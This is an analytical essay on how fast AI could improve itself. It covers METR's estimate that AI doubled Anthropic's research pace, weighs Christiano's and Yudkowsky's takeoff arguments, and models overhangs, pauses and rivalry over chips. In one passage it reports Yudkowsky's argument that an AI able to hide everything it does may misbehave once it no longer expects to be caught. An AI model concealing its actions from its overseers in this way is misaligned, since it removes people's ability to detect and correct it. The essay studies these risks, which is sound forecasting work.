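The interviews at least suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but they tried far more ideas once AI did the programming. METR heard that AI was still mostly assisting, with people in charge, though there were early signs of AI doing research by itself.

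### Bigger numbers

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. Staff voted by clicking on emoji, and METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

In an earlier survey of 130 Anthropic employees, reported by The Decoder, the median estimate was that a model called Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what question the employees had answered and how long they had spent on it. According to the rest of that title, a real fourfold gain would have been a reason to expect powerful AI radically sooner. In May, METR (2026) made similar criticisms of a survey in one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, including its sample size and the framing of its questions.

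Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes that if each line is as good as before, researchers must be getting more than twice as much done, though others at METR disagree.

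A simple calculation shows how eight times as much code can only double research output. Suppose coding counts for a third of output, meaning that doubling the code and changing nothing else multiplies output by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2. If coding counts for half, output rises by a factor of about 2.8. If AI writes longer code than people do for the same job, the true figure is lower in both cases.

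Even if a researcher gets twelve times as much done, the company doesn't become twelve times as fast. Ten quick experiments may all fail, and a large training run takes weeks no matter how quickly its code was written. The company as a whole sped up far less than the largest of these figures, which comes from a narrow test in which each new Claude model tries to make some training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, a model from May 2025 made the code run at about three times its original speed, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026.

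Anthropic also has an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

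The share of work that Claude leads does not measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because 74 percent of the work would remain. The total gain could be higher because AI also helps with the rest, or lower if people are giving Claude the easier projects. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so a better model could change how the work is rated as well as how much of it Claude leads.

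OpenAI's figures measure which research tasks its systems can complete. In *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks lasting a few days. In November it reported that the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

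This is a large improvement in seven months, but doubling the success rate doesn't necessarily double research output. At 46 percent, the system still fails more than half the time, and someone has to check which attempts worked. If checking takes half an hour and the task would have taken three hours, trying the AI first saves about ten minutes on average at a 23 percent success rate and nearly an hour at 46 percent. If checking takes two hours, trying the AI first loses time at both rates. OpenAI's number would be much more useful alongside the time checking takes and the number of such tasks in a researcher's week.

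None of these company figures has had the outside scrutiny that METR's figure had. They do show a change in the same direction, and they make it hard to argue that AI has no effect on AI research. METR's doubling is still the best of these estimates of how much faster AI is improving.

### Is the loop strong enough to keep going?

A doubling of research speed could be a one-time gain or a stage in an intelligence explosion. Suppose today's AI is ten years from some milestone at the old pace. If research stays at twice that pace, the milestone is five years away. If the pace doubles again each year, research makes two years' worth of old-pace progress in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third, so the milestone is two and a half years away. The two cases look the same after one year because progress up to that point is identical.

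In September 2026, before METR published its results, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated that the research feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, AI would still help its developers make better AI, but each round of improvement would add less than the one before unless people kept supplying more chips and more researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues, in the September paper on the economics of self-improvement discussed above, are sceptical in a different way. They treat self-improvement as a chain in which one weak link can undermine the whole process. They expect growth spurts, which are compatible with METR's finding because progress would also be faster in the first year of a spurt.

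In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, separates three of the links.

- Better AI supplies more research labour. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in capability went with a large rise in useful labour.
- More labour produces more research, even if compute for experiments doesn't keep up. Here he has changed his mind only a little. A speed-up of about two is more than some economists thought possible, but compute could still become the limit later on.
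- More research produces better AI. He sees some evidence that this link is stronger too, since part of the recent progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for example. The less of the speed-up anyone credits to AI, the more of it this link has to explain.

He thinks it is fairly clear that full automation of AI research is coming sooner than he had expected. He also considers an intelligence explosion afterwards moderately more likely, though still far from inevitable.

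The compute link can be checked roughly against the ceilings in the previous section. In the harsher example, where compute made up half of the research input at the start, extra labour could never raise research effort above four times its starting level. With λ at 0.6, that would make software progress at most 2.3 times as fast. METR's main estimate implied 2.8 times under the assumptions above, so if that estimate is right, the ceiling is too low. The bottom of METR's range implied only 1.6 times, which is below the ceiling. The milder example, with a ceiling of 25 times, is consistent with both estimates.

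This is also an easier test than a real takeoff would be, because Anthropic's hardware was growing throughout, while the software feedback loop has to work on the hardware a developer already has. Davidson raises the possibility that many improvements in algorithms only work, or only get discovered, at larger scales of training. If so, a developer whose compute stopped growing would also make slower software progress. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. But its view changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its current one.

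METR's report therefore weakens the assumption that we can predict the loop's later strength from its strength today, though it doesn't refute Naam. While people still have to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most five times as fast, however good the AI is at the other four fifths. When AI can do the last fifth, that limit disappears. The loop could therefore become several times stronger near the end of automation without any change in how hard ideas are to find, so a factor of five or ten is a smaller gap than it sounds. Compute would then be the main remaining constraint, and METR's evidence on compute is the weakest part of its case.

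Answering Naam and Cunningham properly would require measuring how much software progress changes when AI improves but compute stays the same. A company could approximate this by giving one research team a newer model but no extra chips, then comparing its results with those of a similar team that kept the old model.

### What forecasters made of it

Many of the people who follow AI most closely hadn't expected a doubling so soon. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, thezvi reports, and METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. According to thezvi, progress was several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

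The day after the report came out, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She also argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in its safety policy, which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automation of AI research as a plausible cause. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. The disagreement is about a fairly small difference in speed, given METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

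Cotra's extrapolation depends on the speed-up continuing to compound. One year of data can't establish that it will, and she herself calls the extrapolation naive. Still, it is informative that an unremarkable-looking assumption now leads to a date so close.

AI Futures Project also revised its forecasts in November, in an interim update it called "Q3.5". The July 2027 median for top-expert-dominating AI was then eight months away, but that date doesn't indicate how long the takeoff would last.

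Paul Christiano is best known for defending slow takeoff, but his forecast goes further. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slows development down, and he has proposals for slowing it. By his 2018 test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. World output has been growing at only around 3 percent a year, far too slowly to double in four years.

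Superintelligence in late 2027 could make the takeoff fast or slow by his test, depending on how soon the economy reacts. Suppose world output grows by 3 percent a year through 2027, by 20 percent in 2028 and by 100 percent in 2029. Output grows by only about 31 percent in the four years before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff is fast. Now suppose factories and power plants take longer to build, and output grows by 20 percent in 2028, 30 percent in 2029, 50 percent in 2030 and 100 percent in 2031. Output multiplies by about 2.4 in the four years to the end of 2030, so the takeoff is slow.

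In the second case, superintelligence would exist for three years before the economy doubled in a single year, and this would still count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test. The test made more sense when it seemed likely that weaker AI would transform the economy well before superintelligence arrived. If AI research speeds up first and the economy follows years later, economic output is a poor guide to what AI can do. The 2027 date would matter more to a rival developer, or to a government worried about losing control.

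AI researchers as a whole have been less certain. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 published researchers. One question was about an argument that AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Most respondents to that question thought the argument had about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. This shows fairly strong belief in a fast transition but leaves plenty of room for a slow one. They answered about three years before METR's report, and the question was about technology in general, so their answers can't be converted directly into months between human-level AI and superintelligence.

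### What one company's speed can't tell us about racing

METR compared Anthropic in 2026 with Anthropic in 2024 and 2025, and the company had serious competitors in both periods. OpenAI's figures also compare one firm with its own past, so neither set of measurements includes a case without a race.

The doubling is weak evidence that rivalry speeds up development, because a company with no rivals would also want its researchers to try more ideas in a day, and would probably give them the same tools. Fear of falling behind might still have made Anthropic hand over work to Claude sooner than it would have liked. The redactions are better evidence of rivalry, because Anthropic said it was keeping information from other developers. They show that competition affects what firms publish, but not that it makes any of them faster.

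A more informative study would repeat METR's measurement at several developers over several years, using the same tests and dating each model from when staff could first use it. It would also track each firm's lead over the next one. If progress sped up whenever a competitor got close, even after allowing for compute and headcount, that would suggest pressure from rivals speeds up development. It wouldn't be conclusive, because a new technique that spreads through the industry could both narrow the gap between firms and speed everyone up.

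A cleaner comparison would be possible if a court or regulator stopped one leading developer for six months, for reasons unrelated to its progress, while the others could continue. If the others slowed down, they had probably been hurrying because of that competitor. If they kept the same pace, the race with that firm was making little difference to their speed. The comparison would have to account for any chips or researchers they gained from the stopped firm, since these could keep their pace up even if they felt less urgency.

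Even this would mostly be evidence about timelines. To measure takeoff speed, the study would need two dates for each firm, such as when AI first made research twice as fast and when it first made research ten times as fast. So far, only the first of these dates is available, for one company, and it could be off by several months.

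## Does competition before human-level AI make the later takeoff slower?

Early competition could slow the later takeoff by using up easy progress before takeoff begins. It could also speed takeoff up, because competitors buy chips that can run automated researchers once AI can do research. The outcome depends mostly on whether racing adds more to software or to hardware.

### Christiano's argument

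Christiano made his case for slow takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. The argument has four steps:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI will already be very valuable, because it can do almost as much for economic growth and military power.
3. People will see this coming and invest heavily, so someone will build the worse version about as soon as it is possible.
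4. By the time the better version is possible, developers will have made most of the easy improvements, and nobody will be able to pull far ahead in one jump.

Suppose a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano says that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, because its owner would have earned absurd profits for six months. If so, somebody should already have built that weaker AI.

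The third step depends on competition. In a neglected field, large improvements can go undiscovered for years because hardly anyone is looking for them. In an exchange about the essay, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human Go players. Christiano attributed its jump in performance to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had been setting the standard, and said that even then the jump was worth only a few years of progress. He thinks such jumps are much harder in a field where competitors have already spent a lot.

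The argument only requires early investment, which could happen without a race. A company with no rivals might also build the weaker AI for the profits. But it could decide to wait, and then nobody would make those improvements. With five competitors, that would happen only if all five waited.

The argument is mainly about the years before human-level AI, so it doesn't directly show how long takeoff will last. Christiano connects the two through the speed of AI research at the point when AI overtakes people at it. He expects AI to be about as fast as human researchers then. If AI takes about a year to become twice as useful at that point, the feedback loop starts at roughly that pace, rather than at one doubling every ten seconds. The next doublings might take six months and then three. On this view, a gradual run-up rules out a takeoff of hours but not one of a year or two.

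### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky accepts that there will always be some earlier, slightly worse system, but denies that it will have nearly as much effect. He gives the example of a nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next round, but keeps growing if they produce 1,001. If both piles start with 1,000 neutrons, after 10,000 rounds the first has essentially none left and the second has about 22 million, although the two designs are almost identical. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself might likewise come only a month, or even an hour, before one that is great at it.

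This comparison leaves out how long each round takes. A round of neutrons takes a tiny fraction of a second, so a pile can go through 10,000 rounds almost at once. At one round a month, AI research would need more than 800 years to go through the same number. In the worked example earlier, raising the returns to research from 0.75 to 1.5 cut the time for five doublings from 20 months to 12, which is a large difference but far from an overnight explosion. Christiano answers that if some AI could take off in a day, an AI from years earlier could have taken off in a month, so the takeoff would have started with the earlier one.

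Yudkowsky also describes a threshold unrelated to research speed. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing will behave well because it expects to be caught, but one that can hide everything may misbehave. The two could be nearly equal in ability yet have very different effects, and no amount of early investment would make the shift from one to the other gradual.

His other main objection is to the idea that weaker AI will be worth a lot of money. In much of the economy, he says, regulation is the bottleneck. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but then need much longer to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly matter. Similarly, he imagines that a company could build an AI that drives perfectly, and the same technology would end the world a few years before regulators approved the company's cars. Christiano replied that there is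 plenty of room to improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and data centres, and that at least one country would probably allow it.

AI research is an even better example, because a company doesn't need a licence to let its own AI write its code. Christiano predicted in 2021 that before any takeoff, some AI would make people and AI together twice as good at advancing AI. METR's finding at Anthropic is close to this, though Christiano meant the whole field and METR measured one company. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by a powerful prototype whose predecessors had never automated much AI research. That now looks much less likely, since current AIs already do quite a lot of AI research.

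The historical examples are harder to settle. Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10 percent of our effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas developers are trying to make every AI as useful as they can. Yudkowsky also notes that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. Christiano isn't troubled by a few cases like this, because people remember the rare projects that paid off many times over. He would be surprised if a modest amount of research in a crowded, well-funded field suddenly produced something worth far more than it cost.

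### How often has technology jumped?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. Ten events clearly produced a jump of more than a century. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one such jump, but the researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the true rate across all technology is probably lower.

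Some of the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) fit Christiano's argument well. The study counted 73 jumps of ten years or more in 16 measures of product features, such as the size of ships, or about 4.6 per measure. It found only two in the six measures that came closest to a product's main purpose, and neither was large. Engineers put most of their effort into the main purpose, so they are less likely to have missed possible gains there. The German army's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. The jump was quite possibly that large because nobody had wanted a gun like that before. But six measures is a small sample, and the study leaves open whether more effort makes jumps less common.

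Nuclear weapons are the biggest problem for the argument. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful. Physicists had understood the possibility only when it was already worth a huge effort, and the Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The United States was also racing, since it feared that Germany would get the bomb first. This race started too late and too suddenly to use up the gains gradually, and it probably made the jump happen sooner. (It is much less clear that the bombs were a cheaper way to destroy things, which is closer to what Christiano's argument is about.)

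Competition can also produce small improvements whose effects appear all at once. Aeroplanes got faster throughout the 1910s, but they couldn't beat ships across the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 several teams competed for a newspaper's cash prize, and the winners averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks the record jumped because years of gradual gains in speed began to count only once planes had the range. AI could follow the same pattern if it became excellent at most research tasks while people still had to do the last few. Early competition would then give years of warning without preventing the jump.

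Progress in AI itself has been smoother. AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate, either in the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 or in image recognition when AlexNet, an influential neural network, appeared in 2012. But AI was not doing its own research in either case.

### How much money is left to spend?

An overhang is unused room for rapid progress. Three kinds matter here:

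- chips that already exist but are idle or doing other work
- money that investors could spend on AI but haven't yet
- software improvements that researchers could find but haven't yet

If developers use these up gradually before human-level AI, less is left to use suddenly afterwards. Christiano argues that competition makes them do this.

Money is the easiest of the three to estimate. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion in 2025. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the four companies planned to spend about 0.6 percent of it.

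| | Yearly spending | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for 2026 | $0.725 trillion | 0.6% |
| After one tenfold rise | $7.25 trillion | 6% |
| After two tenfold rises | $72.5 trillion | 60% |
| After three tenfold rises | $725 trillion | 600% |

Spending could rise tenfold only twice more without exceeding today's world output, and the second rise would leave 40 percent of that output for everything else. Some of the spending has nothing to do with AI, but even if only half of it were for AI, there would be room for only about 2.5 tenfold rises instead of 2.2. At 77 percent growth a year, each tenfold rise takes four years, so spending could grow this fast for less than a decade unless the economy started growing much faster.

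Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Capital spending has been growing far more slowly than that, though it isn't the same as research spending. A government crash programme could still cause such a jump, especially if it began only after human-level AI had appeared, in which case the money would arrive during the takeoff.

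Even then, a developer couldn't turn all the money into chips at once. Chip factories take years to build, so a developer in a hurry would mostly be outbidding other customers for existing chips. In a takeoff lasting a few months, chips that are idle or can be diverted from other uses matter more than unspent money.

### More chips for the automated researchers

In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered what would happen if hardware became powerful enough for human-level AI long before anyone worked out the software. When the software arrived, chips would be cheap and a developer could run many copies immediately. If hardware were the obstacle instead, the first human-level AI might need the most expensive computers in the world, and developers could add copies only as fast as they could get more hardware.

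Suppose one copy of a human-level AI needs 10,000 chips and a developer can afford exactly that many. If the software arrives ten years later, and the price of chips has halved every two years in the meantime, the same money buys 320,000 chips, enough to run 32 copies.

Competitors are buying as many chips as they can, which weakens the idea that a race makes takeoff slower. But they also use those chips to reach human-level AI earlier, while the software is still inefficient and each copy of the AI needs more hardware. The earlier growth equation gives a rough idea of how these two effects combine.

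If AI reaches human level when the number of chips multiplied by software efficiency reaches a fixed amount, a developer with ten times as many chips reaches it with software a tenth as efficient. If the same product determines how many copies a developer can run, this developer can run only as many copies at that point as one with fewer chips would, but it still has easier software improvements left to make. If the difficulty of doubling efficiency is proportional to efficiency raised to the power β, and β is 0.4, each doubling happens 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times as fast.

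If the developer has ten times the chips but uses nine tenths of them for something else until takeoff, human-level AI arrives with the more efficient software. The developer then moves all the chips to research and runs ten times as many copies. If λ is 0.6, each doubling happens about four times as fast (10^0.6).

| Situation when AI takes over the research | Time for the whole series of doublings |
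|---|---|
| Original chips, all in use | 23 months |
| Ten times the chips, all in use beforehand | About 9 months |
| Ten times the chips, nine tenths of them diverted to AI research at takeoff | About 6 months |
| A tenth of the chips, software ten times as efficient | Almost 5 years |

Putting existing chips to work early lengthens the takeoff from six months to nine, but building ten times as many chips shortens it from 23 months to nine. These figures exclude the compute that experiments need. Including it would make extra chips even more useful. The figures also understate the danger of idle chips, because the developer could immediately use them to train a larger model.

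The last row is the best case for Christiano's argument. If competition leads mainly to better software, human-level AI arrives when developers have fewer chips and have already found the easy improvements, so the takeoff is much longer.

The same distinction helps clarify a dispute from early 2024, when news broke that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted to raise as much as $7 trillion for chip factories. Critics said this would undermine OpenAI's reason for moving quickly, which was to avoid a build-up of unused compute. Defenders replied that chips going directly into AI would give developers steady feedback as their systems grew, and that it would be worse if cheap chips piled up everywhere before anyone learned how to use them. They also argued that specialised AI chips might not be able to run a very different kind of AI.

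The defenders are right about chips that will exist anyway. But Altman wanted to build more chips, so the relevant comparison is between the first two rows, where the critics are right. Specialisation isn't much protection either, because new factories would make whatever kind of chip was most profitable. However, the factories would take years to build, and chips that arrived after takeoff would make no difference.

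### Would it be safer to start sooner?

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI considered "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" the safest combination. The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to make the best case for this view, although its authors don't fully accept it. They agree that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, but argue that a long wait makes a slow takeoff less likely because more chips might accumulate and more companies might join the race. Like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, they also think time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, partly because governments tend to act only once a problem is visible.

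The second reason for hurrying is weaker now because it depended on there being only a handful of leading laboratories, all Western and fairly cautious. By 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek was prominent enough for Whitfill and Wu to include it in their data. The argument about chips is still a reasonable case for using existing hardware sooner, but it doesn't justify a race to build more. Even according to the post, the overhang might not be low now if the race intensifies.

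A commenter on the post objected that companies can't just choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. The objection is mostly right, since a company can't change how quickly ideas get harder to find. It can change how many chips it has when takeoff begins, but it has much more control over how soon human-level AI arrives. A company that hurries therefore gives up time before human-level AI in exchange for a less certain amount of time afterwards.

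Another commenter tried to quantify this with two hypothetical worlds. In the first, AI safety is hard and the technology allows a fast takeoff, so humanity's chance of survival is 0 percent if a company hurries and 1 percent if it doesn't. In the second, overhangs matter a lot, and hurrying raises the chance from 5 percent to 50 percent. If both worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25 percent with hurrying and 3 percent with waiting. But nearly all of hurrying's advantage comes from assuming that it reduces the overhang. If hurrying mainly added chips, and lowered the chance in the second world from 5 percent to 2 percent, its average would be 1 percent, below the 3 percent for waiting.

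### Does a pause make the later takeoff faster?

The opposite policy could have a similar problem. If governments ban large training runs but factories keep making chips, developers will have a lot of unused hardware when the ban ends. The effect of a pause depends on what stops:

- If AI research and chip production both stop for three years, human-level AI and superintelligence both arrive three years later, and the takeoff lasts as long as before.
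- If research stops but chip production continues, developers start again with more chips and the same software. Takeoff is then likely to be shorter.
- If chip production stops but software research continues, human-level AI arrives with fewer chips and better software, so takeoff is likely to be longer.

A ban on using AI for AI research could be especially risky if it ended suddenly. Christiano thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then suddenly started.

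*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* tries to quantify the danger. In its model, takeoff starts when the sum of the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency reaches a fixed level, equivalent to 10^36 operations of training compute. The possible gains in each of the three are limited. Because the threshold is fixed, using up less of the possible gains in one before takeoff means using up more in another.

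When developers use up the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rises slightly, from 25.5 to 28 tenfold improvements a year. It rises much more, from 24 to 52, when the takeoff model includes the copies of an AI that a developer can run after training. Bigger training runs use bigger supercomputers. With 100 times the investment, a developer trains an AI ten times as large on ten times as much data, and the same supercomputer can then run ten times as many copies. The takeoff model assumes that having ten times as many copies roughly triples research output.

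The post argues that a pause in software research would have a similar effect to extra investment, because both leave more software improvements to find during takeoff, but it doesn't simulate a pause. If this argument is right, the model is as much a reason not to race to spend money as a reason not to pause. It would support work on more efficient software, including work by open-source developers who can't afford large training runs. In the model, extra early investment makes no difference if timelines are long enough for spending to reach its limit before takeoff anyway.

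The size of these effects means very little, because several of the post's parameters are arbitrary, including one that makes improvement 100 times faster after takeoff begins. The post also measures the takeoff's highest speed rather than its length. The direction of the effects is more believable, because raising the growth of investment in Davidson's 2023 model also made takeoff faster. One reader objected that the money pool shouldn't be fixed. The unused room depends on the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run, and the total number of chips keeps growing. If the largest run uses a tenth of them, a developer could suddenly grow it tenfold. Using a larger share earlier would leave less room for such a jump, so the post's model probably underestimates the benefit of spending quickly now.

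Whether a pause helps also depends on how much time it takes away later. Another commenter on the post about short timelines guessed that a six-month pause might shorten a more advanced stage by three months, because about half of progress would continue during the pause. The pause is then worthwhile only if a month at the later stage is worth less than two months now. A different commenter thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research, which would make the pause a mistake. But this assumes that all three lost months come out of the takeoff. If the pause ends five years before human-level AI, developers will probably use up the spare chips long before takeoff starts, so the danger is greatest when a pause ends just before human-level AI.

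### When early racing lengthens the takeoff

Early racing lengthens the takeoff if it makes developers find software improvements sooner or use chips that would have existed anyway. It is more likely to have this effect if spending rises steadily over many years and each weaker AI system is useful enough for developers to build it. Racing shortens the takeoff if it pays for chips that nobody would otherwise have made, or if it begins so late that large amounts of money and computing power arrive after human-level AI. If racing speeds up chips and software equally, the takeoff starts and ends sooner but lasts about as long.

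Racing probably has a larger effect on chips than on new ideas. Fear of falling behind helps persuade investors to pay for data centres, and the 77 percent rise in capital spending is consistent with that, although some of the spending would have happened without a race. More money doesn't buy new ideas as easily, because good researchers are scarce. So early racing probably shortens the takeoff somewhat, even if it makes the years beforehand more gradual.

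The best reason to doubt this is METR's finding that Anthropic's software progress sped up while its compute kept growing at the usual rate. If other developers are doing the same, they may reach human-level AI with fewer chips and better software than older forecasts assumed, and the takeoff would be longer. But nobody has measured how much competition contributed to that speed-up.

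## Does dividing compute, researchers and ideas among rivals slow each of them?

Dividing compute, researchers and ideas among rivals slows each of them if the total stays the same. Three developers with a third of the chips each would go through takeoff more slowly than one developer with all of them. But rivals also raise money for chips that a single developer might never have bought, and at recent growth rates spending triples in about a year.

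The research feedback loop runs separately inside each company. A developer's automated researchers use the chips it owns or rents, its private code and its records of failed experiments. Any improvement they find goes into that developer's next model. A competitor benefits only if it hears about the improvement or discovers it independently.

### Splitting one project into three

In the worked example, one project completed the series of doublings in 23 months. Suppose three developers split its chips and staff equally just as takeoff begins. Each keeps a copy of the software and shares nothing with the others after that. With λ at 0.6, a third of the research effort gives each developer (1/3)^0.6, or 0.52, of the single project's speed, so each takes about 45 months to complete the same doublings.

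Each developer has a third of the big project's researchers but runs at half its speed, because many researchers in the big project were duplicating each other's work. With no duplication (λ = 1), each would run at a third of the big project's speed.

The table shows how long the series takes each of several equal rivals if rivalry also increases the total amount of chips and staff.

| Total resources, compared with the single project | Two rivals | Three rivals | Five rivals |
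|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 35 months | 45 months | 61 months |
| Twice as much | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| Three times as much | 18 months | 23 months | 32 months |
| Six times as much | 12 months | 15 months | 21 months |

If rivalry triples the total, each of three rivals has as much as the single project would have had, and the slowdown disappears.

The 45-month figure assumes that the developers separate at the start of takeoff. If they had always been separate, each would have had only a third of the chips before takeoff too, and would have needed software three times as efficient to reach human-level AI. That requires about 1.6 more doublings of efficiency, which would delay human-level AI by at least 14 months at the recent rate of one doubling every nine months. Each developer would then run as many copies of the AI as the single project, but its remaining ideas would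 be about 1.55 times as hard to find, so its takeoff would last about 36 months. Including the initial delay, superintelligence would come 27 months later than with the single project.

In practice, compute is divided unequally. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each developer's compute at the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, 0.6 million. These estimates are rough, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. On the central estimates, OpenAI had 28 percent of the five developers' total, so even the largest developer had much less compute than a merged project would have.

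Rivals also rent chips to each other. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. Such deals partly reverse the division of compute, since a company whose research is going slowly may earn more by renting out its chips than by using them. They also give the chips' owner some control over a competitor's takeoff. Either side can cancel the Anthropic agreement on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

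The split would matter less if progress were limited mainly by the time needed to build each model. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, an improvement helps further research only after it has been built into a successor model. Suppose a small gain in one model produces a gain 1.5 times as large in the next, and each model takes six months to build. Then the gains can't double faster than about every ten months, whether the developer has all the chips or a third of them.

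### Does rivalry bring in enough extra chips?

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in compute spending at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nobody knows how much of this growth is due to rivalry.

Epoch AI estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so there are still chips for them to bid for. But the total computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Developers whose compute grows three- or fourfold a year must therefore be taking a larger share of the supply, which they can't do for many more years.

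Bidding also raises the price of compute. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute spending, and went from an operating profit to a loss. Short-term compute typically costs more per unit. If three rivals tripled their total spending but got only twice as many chips, each would take 30 months instead of 23.

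### What economists know about research races

Economists have mostly asked whether more rivals bring an invention sooner. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), several firms compete for one prize, such as a patent. Each firm invests once, at the start, and investing more gives it a better chance of success in every later month. With an extra rival, each firm invests less because it is less likely to win, but the invention still comes sooner on average because more firms are trying. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde reworked the model in 1980 so that firms pay for research continuously until one of them wins. In their version, an extra rival makes each firm spend more, and the invention again comes sooner.

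This seems to contradict the three-way split, where dividing the work slowed everyone down. One reason for the difference is that firms in these models can buy as much research as they like without driving up its price. The other is chance, since any of the rivals might find a breakthrough first. Suppose one project has a 10 percent chance each year of finding a crucial breakthrough, so the average wait is ten years. If three rivals divide its budget equally, with λ at 0.6, each has about a 5.2 percent chance a year. Their combined chance is about 15.5 percent, and the average wait falls to about six and a half years.

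So splitting resources among rivals could help if takeoff depends on one discovery that nobody knows how to make, although a single project could get the same benefit by setting up three independent teams. Splitting helps much less if takeoff consists of twenty doublings that build on each other, because every developer needs all of them. Also, in the patent models, a firm that has worked for ten years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday, which is plainly untrue of AI. I expect the models to be a better guide to when the first human-level AI arrives than to how long takeoff lasts afterwards.

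Rivals probably duplicate a lot of work. As Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, companies use most of their research compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. If three companies each use a month of compute to learn that the same idea fails, two of those three months are wasted.

Other research looks at how hard firms try to innovate. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied British industries and found that innovation, measured by patents, rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Their explanation is that evenly matched firms innovate to get ahead of their competitors, while a firm that is behind may give up if catching up would earn it only a small profit.

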